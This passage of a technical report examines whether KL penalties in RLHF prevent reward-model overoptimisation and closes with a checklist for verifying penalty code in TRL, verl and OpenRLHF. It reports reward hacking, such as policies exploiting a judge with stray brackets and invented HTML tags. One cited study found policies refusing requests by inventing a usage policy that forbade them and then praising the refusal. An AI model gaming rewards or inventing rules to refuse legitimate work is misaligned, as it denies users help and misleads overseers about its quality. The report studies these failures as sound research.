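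## Whether a small divergence prevents overoptimisation

Even if the estimate tracks the drift, the gradient reduces it, and the policy settles as close to the reference as the developer intended, the model may not be any better as a result. Checking whether it is requires knowing the true quality of the responses as well as their scores.

### The gold-reward experiments

Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained a policy to maximise a proxy's score. Because the gold model could score any response, they could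 see exactly when the proxy's score stopped tracking the gold score.

The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold reward under PPO followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at log d = a/b − 1, and the curve is back at its starting value when log d = a/b. That is 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the drift. If quality peaks at 10 nats, a policy at 74 nats would be no better than it was before training, provided the curve holds that far out. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher. A larger policy peaked at almost the same drift as a smaller one.

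Those runs had no KL penalty. In other runs, Gao and colleagues added the penalty to the reward and varied β. The gold reward at a given drift was the same for every β. A larger β only made the policy settle sooner, so they compared the penalty to early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given drift, but the extra reward was spurious because the gold reward did not rise with it. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

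Early stopping can help a lot, since it avoids the decline after the peak. But the developer has to know roughly where the peak is, which depends on both the reward model and the training method. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a drift of log n − (n − 1)/n. Even with n = 60,000 this is only 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more drift for the same improvement, so no safe number of nats carries over from one method to another.

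A similar curve fits the win rates of methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for a bias towards long answers changed the trade-off but did not prevent overoptimisation.

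Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much fresh labels help. If a developer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by b · d · log k. This assumes that distances add up across rounds and that a and b stay the same. The gain comes from correcting the reward model, which a KL penalty does not do.

### Reward hacking with and without a penalty

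Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is computed. The most favourable recent evidence for the penalty comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although the paper aims to replace the penalty. Its method penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient, on the theory that exploits lie on narrow peaks of the reward and that penalising the gradient steers training towards flatter peaks. All the results below are for Qwen2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm rows give the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to those in the dataset, and the GSM8K rows give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

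| Test and source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
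| GSM8K, rule-based checker | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based checker | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The judge was a small language model that could reward wrong answers even though it was shown the correct one. Without a KL penalty, policies learned to exploit this with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy lost nearly all its accuracy. The penalty prevented that collapse. With a rule-based checker, the same penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points.

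The AlpacaFarm rows are harder to reconcile with the early-stopping finding. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, so the unpenalised policies should have been about as good as the penalised ones, but they were 4 to 9 points worse. The penalty may do more than early stopping does, or tuning may have improved the penalised results, since the researchers tried up to five values of β and reported the best. The quality of the reward model mattered more than the penalty or its tuning. When the researchers repeated the process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a new starting model and reward model each time, the win rate with the KL penalty ranged from 25% to 38%.

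The same paper gives a reason to doubt that drift alone determines quality. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a win rate of 62% with the best fixed β and 78% with periodic resets of the reference. At a similar proxy reward, the runs with resets had a much higher gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also reports, on the same task, that raising β kept the policy closer to the reference, but a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate drift. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty controlling how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

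The least favourable result comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Policies trained against judges that did not reason before scoring came close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. With the largest of these judges and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the researchers tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every run showed similar reward hacking.

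The algorithm may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides the reward by the group's standard deviation. Their penalty was in the loss, so the division did not scale it. As responses approach the maximum score, their rewards become nearly identical, so the division magnifies small differences and the penalty loses weight relative to the reward when hacking is most advanced. The experiments with gradient regularisation used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

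Liu and colleagues also found that high gold scores can be misleading. Training against judges that reason before scoring produced policies with high gold scores, but manual inspection showed that the policies earned them by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then praising the refusal. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions didn't stop this. A similar policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, also did well on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped, but anyone comparing runs by gold score alone would have counted them as successes.

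In two other settings the penalty made only a small difference. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models earned reward for being certain of their own answers, and a KL penalty with a β of 0.005 moderately slowed their collapse. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in systems of rules, and a KL penalty changed their behaviour only marginally. According to the paper, this is because the search continues as long as some loophole still earns reward.

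A penalty can even preserve hacks. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), both correct answers and hacks earn reward. With some settings, training without a penalty left a smaller share of hacks than in the base model's mix, and accuracy was 97.8%. A penalty with β = 0.3 restored the original mix and cut accuracy to 82.1%. This matches the formula for the ideal policy. Every accepted answer earns the same reward, so the ideal policy raises all their probabilities by the same factor and their proportions stay the same. With other settings, the unpenalised policy ended up producing only hacks, so a pull towards the original mix would be an improvement.

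### What an average can hide

The divergence is an average over responses, so a policy can have a small one and still do something drastic now and then. Suppose the reference produces a certain harmful output once in a billion responses, and training raises that to 1%, leaving the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. The drift is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / (1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

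Few training runs would treat a divergence of 0.15 nats as a warning. But it is enough to make an output ten million times as likely, raising its probability from one in a billion to 1%. A service that answers a million requests a day would then produce that output ten thousand times a day. At 10 nats, the divergence of Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model, the output could appear in just over half of all responses.

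Sampling makes the problem worse. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of not including the output. In such a batch, k1 is −0.01 and k3 is 0.00005 on every sample, so by either formula the policy appears to have hardly moved. A single occurrence of the output raises the batch average to about 0.24. A developer needs about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the output at least once.

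The gradient is more sensitive to the output than the average is, provided the policy samples it. With k1 in the reward and β = 0.04, the penalty subtracts 0.64 from the reward for each occurrence. The ideal policy produces the output 1% of the time if it earns about 0.65 more than the alternatives, but half the time if it earns 0.83 more. A penalty that looks adequate against one exploit can therefore fail against another that earns a slightly higher reward.

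By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ between policy and reference by at most √(drift/2). If response quality is scored on that scale, a drift of 0.02 nats can raise or lower its average by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1 and rules out nothing, so the guarantee is strong only for policies that have learned very little.

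### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The one-in-a-billion example needs an output whose reward justifies its cost. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when such outputs are available without limit. They write the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The answer turns on whether the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

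P(reward > x) · e^(sx) → ∞ for every s > 0.

Their theorem applies to a reward that is heavy-tailed, with a finite mean, over the reference's responses. For any target reward and any positive limit on the divergence, some policy reaches the target and stays within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of all responses that score above a threshold t to c/t and scaling down the rest. The average reward rises by at least about c, because those responses all score more than t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(reward > t)), which falls to zero as t increases because, with a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

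When c = 1, the average reward rises by about 1.5 whatever the threshold if the reference's reward has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. If it has an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the average rises by about 1, again whatever the threshold.

| Threshold t | Drift, heavy tail | Drift, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
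| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the exponential tail, extreme responses are so rare that raising their probability always adds about a nat of KL divergence, while a similar change with the heavy tail adds almost none.

If true quality is light-tailed, it stays at the reference's level as the divergence approaches zero. The policy can then earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than before training, an outcome that gives the paper its title. The proof holds even if error and quality are not independent, but it assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is normally true of a reward model. It shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow during training, and they note that a bounded reward rules the problem out.

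More encouragingly, they also prove that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, the ideal policy's quality grows without bound as β approaches zero. Under these conditions, weakening the penalty would only help.

That is not what happened in the gold-reward experiments, where quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there were not independent of quality, and a small example of theirs shows why that matters. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact except for mediocre responses, those with a quality between −1 and 1, whose scores contain a random error with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors, because excellent responses are much rarer. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0. It should be 1, because the best of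 the mediocre responses need the least luck, but quality still stops improving.)

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether scores for random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. The best string they found in a search for high scores received 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

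A KL penalty is therefore a good defence against gibberish of this kind. The one-in-a-billion output has a log probability of about −21, so the policy incurs a much smaller penalty for producing it than for producing gibberish. The exploits to worry about are fluent ones that the reference could plausibly have written, such as flattery or a confident claim to have checked the answer. Exploitation doesn't require heavy tails either, since the judges that Liu and colleagues' policies exploited could award no more than 9.

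### Chi-squared penalties

The KL divergence charges for the logarithm of a probability ratio, which is why a ten-million-fold increase costs so little. The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1], with y sampled from π.

This divergence is about 100,000 for the policy that produces the harmful output 1% of the time, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15. The variance of k3 involves the same divergence with the two models exchanged.

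In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from it. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward over the reference's behaviour, and express the gains from training in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 and a measured gain of 0.4, the true gain is at least 0.125. The measured gain cannot exceed √χ², which is 0.5 here, and at this correlation the true gain is guaranteed to be positive only if the measured gain is more than 60% of that maximum. The same limit rules out the heavy-tail loophole whenever the reward's variance under the reference is finite, because a small chi-squared divergence then permits only a small gain. For agents that act over many steps, the paper computes the divergence over the situations a policy encounters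 and the actions it takes in them, not just over its choice in each situation.

Similarly, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting in methods that train on a fixed set of preference data. They propose a one-line change to DPO, a popular method of this kind, that introduces the chi-squared divergence. They prove that the policy trained this way competes with any policy the data covers well, without requiring the data to cover every policy.

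The main objection to these guarantees is that they depend on a very severe penalty. If the reference finds a correct solution once in a million attempts and the policy learns to find it 1% of the time, the chi-squared divergence would be 100, so the penalty would suppress the correct solution as well as the exploits. The divergence is also enormous at ordinary distances from the reference. For normal distributions of equal width, it is e^(2·KL) − 1, which reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 0.35 nats and nearly 500 million at 10 nats. Changing the divergence also doesn't help with outputs that the policy never samples. The batch of 64 responses misses the harmful output 53% of the time under either penalty.

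### When the reference is a prediction

All of this assumes that the reference is a good model to stay near. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question this assumption for language models, whose reference is built to predict what people write. They prove that a KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person.

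Suppose the trusted person would never take a certain action in some unfamiliar situation. A predictor with no data on the person in that situation can't rule the action out, and might give it a probability of 1%. A policy that always takes the action there incurs a penalty of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the penalty compared the policy with the actual person, it would be infinite. Further strange actions can add little to the penalty, because once the first is in the text, a good predictor gives similar actions a higher probability.

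Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes it, but when they fine-tuned a language model, they found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. When Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the reward, the penalty likewise kept the text fluent but didn't stop it from being offensive, because the reference could predict objectionable text too.

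Their proposed remedy replaces "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would avoid actions that the trusted person might decline, so the predictor's uncertainty would count against an action rather than in its favour. The proposal is still theoretical, and an agent that followed it strictly might do very little in unfamiliar situations.

### Loss of variety at the optimum

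Korbak and colleagues defended the penalty as a way to preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. Mode collapse means that the policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of response. The formula for the ideal policy shows how the objective itself can ask for this. For any two responses A and B,

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

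Suppose the reference produces responses A and B equally often, and a reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. The ideal policy produces A 2.7 times as often as B with β = 0.1, 148 times as often with β = 0.02, and 22,000 times as often with β = 0.01. If the rewards are equal, the ratio is the same as in the reference at every β, so a correct solution that was a hundred times rarer than another remains a hundred times rarer.

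*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. The proof correctly shows that the ideal policy gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference does, but a response that appears once in 22,000 samples also meets this condition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL term only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to hold it back. Its alternative divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that the ideal policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

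This kind of collapse can also be overoptimisation. Suppose ten equally good answers are equally likely under the reference, and the reward model slightly overrates one of them. With a small β, the ideal policy gives that answer almost every time. Its divergence from the reference is only about log 10, or 2.3 nats, and all of it comes from the reward model's error.

### Estimators and placements under a learned reward

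The choice of estimator and placement should matter most when the reward is learned and flawed. A few studies come close to testing this. Amini and colleagues found in their film-review experiments that training with exact sums over the vocabulary gave more reward at low divergence than training with sampled log ratios. But a sentiment classifier was both the reward and the measure of success, so a policy that exploited the classifier would also have appeared successful.

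*REINFORCE++* (2025) compares a method of that name with GRPO under a learned reward model. GRPO's divergence rose much faster, which the paper interprets as reward hacking. But the final scores were 46.7 for REINFORCE++ and 46.8 for GRPO, so the extra drift did no visible harm. The paper credits the result to how the methods normalise rewards, but they also differ in the number of responses per prompt.

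What seems to be missing is an experiment that changes only the estimator or its placement, trains on a learned reward, and measures quality independently. The ideal policies give some idea of what it would find. Suppose a single exploit earns more than all other responses, which earn the same as each other, and β is 0.1. The table shows how large its advantage must be before the ideal policy produces it half the time:

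| Exploit's probability under the reference | Reverse KL (k1 in the reward) | Forward KL (k3 as a loss) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 0.20 |
| One in a billion | 2.07 | 0.20 |

The reverse KL protects more against rarer exploits, while the protection from the forward KL hardly changes with rarity, for the same reason that the one-in-a-million response could reach 90%. At equal β, k3 as a loss should therefore allow more overoptimisation than k1 in the reward once the policy has sampled an exploit. The token-level version that GRPO uses should be even weaker when a harmless-looking opening leads to the exploit, because it doesn't penalise the opening for what follows. With k1 as a loss, quality should rise and fall as it does without any penalty, apart from added noise. With k3 in the reward, training will probably collapse before overoptimisation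 becomes the main concern.

It is much less clear what would happen at equal drift. The reverse-KL optimum has the highest measured reward of any policy at its distance from the reference, but in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the extra measured reward from a penalty came with no gain in gold reward. If that holds generally, the working forms of the penalty would differ in how easily a developer can stop the policy at a chosen distance, but hardly at all in the model's quality at that distance.

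## How to check that a training run is being held near its reference

A low KL curve may mean that the penalty is working, but it may also mean that the run was short, that the metric compares the wrong two models, or that the model would have stayed close without the penalty. The checks below distinguish these cases. They are ordered from least to most work, starting with one that needs only the run's settings and ending with one that needs a second training run.

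### Reading the settings

The effect of the penalty depends on its estimator, where it is applied, whether gradients flow through it, how the code averages it over tokens, whether an importance weight multiplies it, and how the software samples the text. The run's saved configuration is the best place to find these settings, because documentation can be inconsistent. For example, verl's *Config Explanation* gives the default coefficient for a penalty in the reward as 0.005 in a sample file and as 0.001 in the text below it.

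| Library | Default or example | Settings for the reverse-KL gradient on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO trainer | No penalty; k3 as a loss if `beta` is above 0 | Possibly `use_bias_correction_kl=True`, token by token |
| TRL, PPO trainer | k1 in the reward, β = 0.05, temperature 0.7 | `kl_estimator="k1"`, `temperature=1.0` |
| verl | No penalty; if switched on, k3 as a loss or k1 in the reward | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty=kl` |
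| OpenRLHF | Example script: k2 as a loss, β = 0.00001 | `--algo.kl.estimator k1`, without `--algo.kl.use_loss` |

The recommended settings for verl and OpenRLHF follow an appendix to *A Comedy of Estimators*. The appendix uses OpenRLHF's older option names, which no longer work in version 0.10.2, according to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*. For the SkyRL library, the appendix recommends `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"`. With k1 in the reward, the algorithm should subtract a baseline without dividing by the group's standard deviation, for the reasons given earlier. Open Instruct's code should also be checked, since Tang and Munos named it among the libraries that may differentiate the estimate.

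With TRL's default of β = 0, the GRPO trainer doesn't load the reference model or log the divergence, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. Judging by its name, the trainer's `use_bias_correction_kl` option seems to apply the importance weight that DeepSeek added to k3. If the code differentiates that weight, the option gives the correct gradient for each token. The test in the next step can confirm this.

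TRL's PPO trainer puts the KL estimate in the reward. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* offers k3 as an alternative to k1 and quotes Schulman's praise of k3. A developer who switches from k1 to k3 there would replace a working penalty with one that pushes the policy away from the reference.

The default sampling temperature of 0.7 also affects k1. If the code divides both models' logits by 0.7 before computing log probabilities, k1 measures the divergence between two sharpened distributions. In the two-response example, that divergence would be 0.32 nats instead of 0.193. If the code doesn't rescale the logits, the samples come from a different distribution than the one used to compute the log probabilities.

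The k3 code in verl limits each token's value to 10, and no gradient flows through a value above that limit. When k3 is used as a loss, it therefore stops pulling on a token once the policy makes that token about 14 times less likely, or about 60,000 times more likely, than the reference does. In the earlier example, where training cuts B's probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the limit reduces the average pull on B's logit from 0.1 to 0.00001, about a seventieth of the correct reverse-KL pull. The limit also hides spikes, so the value of 4.3 million that Ren and colleagues saw would appear as 10.

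Adding a plus sign to the estimator's name, as in `k3+`, avoids this by combining k3's value with k2's gradient, which has no such limit. The documentation listed this option long before it worked. MaxwellJryao (2026), a contributor to verl, found that every estimator with a plus sign crashed at the first step that used it, and fixed the bug in April 2026. One of the contributor's usage examples puts `k3+` in the reward, where the plus sign has no effect because no gradient flows through the penalty. The result is ordinary k3 in the reward, the form that collapsed in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

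By default, verl also generates samples for 1,024 prompts at a time and splits them into four updates of 256 prompts each. The samples come from the current model only for the first update, so even k2 used as a loss has the wrong gradient on the other three unless the code adds an importance weight.

A KL penalty with the correct formula can still have too small a coefficient to matter. OpenRLHF's example script uses k2 as a loss with a coefficient of 0.00001. At a typical log ratio of 0.14, the penalty adds about a millionth to a token's gradient coefficient, compared with around 1 from the advantage.

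### Testing the gradient on a small model

A model with two parameters is enough to test the penalty code. *A Comedy of Estimators* uses one that writes sequences of zeros and ones. The probability that the next symbol is a one is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · c))),

where c is the number of ones so far, and a and b are the parameters. With short sequences, a program can list every possible output and compute the divergence and its gradient exactly.

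Suppose the sequences have two symbols, the reference has a = b = 0, and the policy has a = 0 and b = 2. The two models then differ only after a first symbol of one, when the policy writes another one 88% of the time and the reference 50%. The correct penalty should lower b and also make that first one less likely. The table shows what different versions of the code would give on average:

| Code under test | Average value | Gradient on a | Gradient on b |
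|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.164 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.164 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| k2 as a loss, per token | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| k3 as a loss, per token | 0.164 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| k3 as a loss, arguments swapped | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| k1 as a loss | 0.164 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.164 | −0.003 | −0.085 |

In either placement, k1 and k3 would pass a test that checks only the average value. Used as a loss, k3 would also pass a test of the gradient on a, because its value of 0.190 is coincidentally close to the right answer, but it would fail on b. Token-level k2 gives the right gradient on b but too low a gradient on a, because it leaves out the effect of the first symbol on the second.

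The order of the two sets of log probabilities in PyTorch's k3 function sets the direction of the divergence, and it is easy to swap them by mistake. If they are reversed and the samples come from the policy, the function estimates the chi-squared divergence minus the KL divergence, but still returns plausible nonnegative numbers.

The test should call the trainer's own loss function, including its masks and averaging, on all four sequences weighted by their probabilities, which removes sampling noise. With 1,000 random sequences instead, the standard error of the gradient on a is about 0.006 for k1 in the reward, small enough to catch most of the errors in the table. Adding padding to one sequence should leave the result unchanged.

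### Training with the reward switched off

The small-model test covers the loss function but not the rest of the training program. To test the rest, a developer can set every reward to zero, start from a policy that has already moved away from the reference, and see whether the penalty brings it back. A later checkpoint from the run being checked is a good starting point because it has drifted in the way the penalty has to oppose. Weight decay and any bonus for varied output should be off because they also move the model.

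The two-response example shows what to expect. The policy starts with A at 80%, against 50% in the reference. After five updates with exact average gradients and a learning rate of 1, the divergence changes as follows:

| Penalty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| k3 as a loss | 0.193 | 0.0003 |
| k1 as a loss | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.193 | 0.473 |

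In a real model, noise can increase the divergence when k1 is used as a loss, and token-level k3 may barely reduce it, as in Tang and Munos's distillation test.

A second run that starts from the reference is a useful control. At the reference, the correct gradient coefficient is zero for every sample, so the model shouldn't move, but with k1 as a loss, its weights wander.

This test shows the direction of the penalty but little about its strength. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so with no reward in the loss a β of 0.001 can move the model about as fast as a β of 0.1. When the penalty is in the reward, standard GRPO has the same effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation. DAPO also complicates the test because its filter discards groups with equal rewards, which here means all of them.

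### Measuring drift outside the training loop

The drift measurement should use new responses from the current policy at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p truncation and without a minimum length. Validation samples may not meet these conditions. For example, verl by default always chooses the most likely token during validation, which biases k1 in the same way as truncation.

The same program should then score each response under both the policy and the original model, computing the KL over the full vocabulary at each position to reduce noise. A developer who kept the original weights and some checkpoints can do this after training, even if they didn't log KL during the run. The KL between the original model and itself should be zero. If it isn't, a likely cause is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. Hugging Face keeps the model's own dropout setting unless the user turns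 dropout off.

If the reference moved during training, the divergence from the latest reference is also worth recording separately. `actor/ppo_kl` in verl and `policy/approxkl_avg` in TRL's PPO trainer compare the policy with a recent version of itself, not with a reference model. TRL's PPO trainer logs the divergence from the reference as `objective/kl`, according to Hugging Face.

Training logs should show the average total KL estimate per response beside the mean per token. If the token mean covers all tokens in the batch, multiplying it by the average response length gives the average total. This doesn't work if the code averages within each response first. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.05 nats each and another has 1,900 tokens at 0.001 nats each. Their totals are 5 and 1.9 nats, an average of 3.45. The mean over all tokens is 0.00345 nats, and multiplying it by the average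 length of 1,000 tokens gives the correct 3.45. Averaging within each response first gives a mean of 0.0255 nats, and the same multiplication gives 25.5.

### How many responses to sample

For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus h nats, the number of independent responses is

n = (1.96 · σ / h)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate for one response. The film-review experiment of Amini and colleagues gives a realistic value. Their k1 estimate from 512 responses had a standard deviation of 0.16 around 6.76 nats, so σ was about 0.16 × √512, or 3.6 nats. To measure that drift to within 10%, or 0.68 nats, would take about 110 responses. Exact sums over the vocabulary would reduce this to about 50.

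Before any measurements exist, the normal distributions of equal width used earlier give a rough guide. Their log ratio has a variance of twice the divergence, which implies σ = 3.7 at 6.76 nats, close to the measured value. The number of responses for a precision of 10% is then about 770 divided by the drift:

| Drift | Responses needed with k1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 7,700 |
| 1 nat | 770 |
| 10 nats | 77 |

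These figures apply to a fixed set of prompts. If the aim is to estimate drift on prompts in general, the differences between prompts count too:

variance of the estimate = σ_b² / P + σ² / (P · m),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the average drift between prompts, P the number of prompts and m the number of responses to each. Suppose σ_b is 3 nats and σ is 3.6. Two hundred responses to 200 different prompts give a standard error of 0.33 nats. The same number spread over only 20 prompts gives 0.72. A precision of 0.68 nats would take about 185 prompts with one response each.

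A precise average doesn't rule out rare changes. If an output never appears in 200 responses, its probability could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence.

### Looking beyond the average

The same samples can show where the drift comes from. Averaging by prompt shows whether a few kinds of request account for most of it. Averaging by token position can show whether the policy has learned a new way to open its answers, which concentrates the drift in the first few tokens, or writes differently throughout.

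It also helps to read the text around the tokens with the largest log ratios, positive or negative. Large positive values mark text that the policy now writes but the reference rarely would, such as a phrase that a reward model scores too highly. Large negative values mark text that the policy has become much less likely to write, so its own samples contain few of them.

Samples from the reference are much better than samples from the policy for finding lost behaviour, and they also give the forward KL. In the example in which B falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, a batch of 29 reference responses has a 95% chance of containing B, whose log ratio of 6.9 is easy to spot. Reaching the same chance with samples from the policy would take about 30,000 responses.

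Both measurements should include some prompts unlike the training data, because the penalty acts only on the training prompts.

### Comparing with an unpenalised run

The earlier tests can show that a penalty works in principle, but measuring how much difference it makes requires a run without the penalty (β = 0). A KL curve that levels off is not enough evidence. Lambert shows a β = 0 run whose KL curve rises and then wanders, and describes this shape as healthy.

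The unpenalised control run should use the same data, settings and starting model. Plotting reward against drift for both runs, as Tang and Munos did, distinguishes three outcomes. If both runs reach the same drift after the same number of steps, the penalty has no noticeable effect. If both follow the same curve but the penalised run stops earlier along it, the penalty is limiting drift but also lowering the reward reached. If the penalised run drifts less at the same reward, the penalty has led to a solution closer to the reference.

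Ziegler and colleagues found that different random seeds can produce quite different drifts at the same β, so a small gap between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. Another check is to add a run with a larger β, which should end with less drift if the penalty is working.

In TRL's GRPO trainer, a control run with β set to a tiny positive number such as 10⁻⁸ loads the reference model and logs the trained model's divergence from it, while the penalty has almost no effect on training.

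### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The average KL stays negative | Truncated sampling, a forced minimum length, padding, or stale samples | Measure again on fresh, untruncated responses |
| The KL is above zero before the first update | Dropout, the wrong reference weights, or log probabilities from two different programs | Score the reference against itself |
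| The KL curve is the same at every β | k1 as a loss, a very small β, or a coefficient for a penalty that is off | Read the settings, then train with the reward off |
| The KL grows faster as β rises | k2 or k3 in the reward, or noise from k1 as a loss | Test the gradient on the small model |
| The KL is near zero, but the text has clearly changed | A metric that compares recent policies, or a reference that was reset | Measure against the original model |
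| The KL has sudden spikes | k3 on tokens that the policy has nearly dropped | List the largest log ratios |
| The token mean is low, but the response total is high | Long responses, or a penalty that ignores later tokens | Plot drift by position and response length |
| The KL is low and the reward doesn't improve | β is too large, or the reference is too old | Compare with a run at β = 0 |
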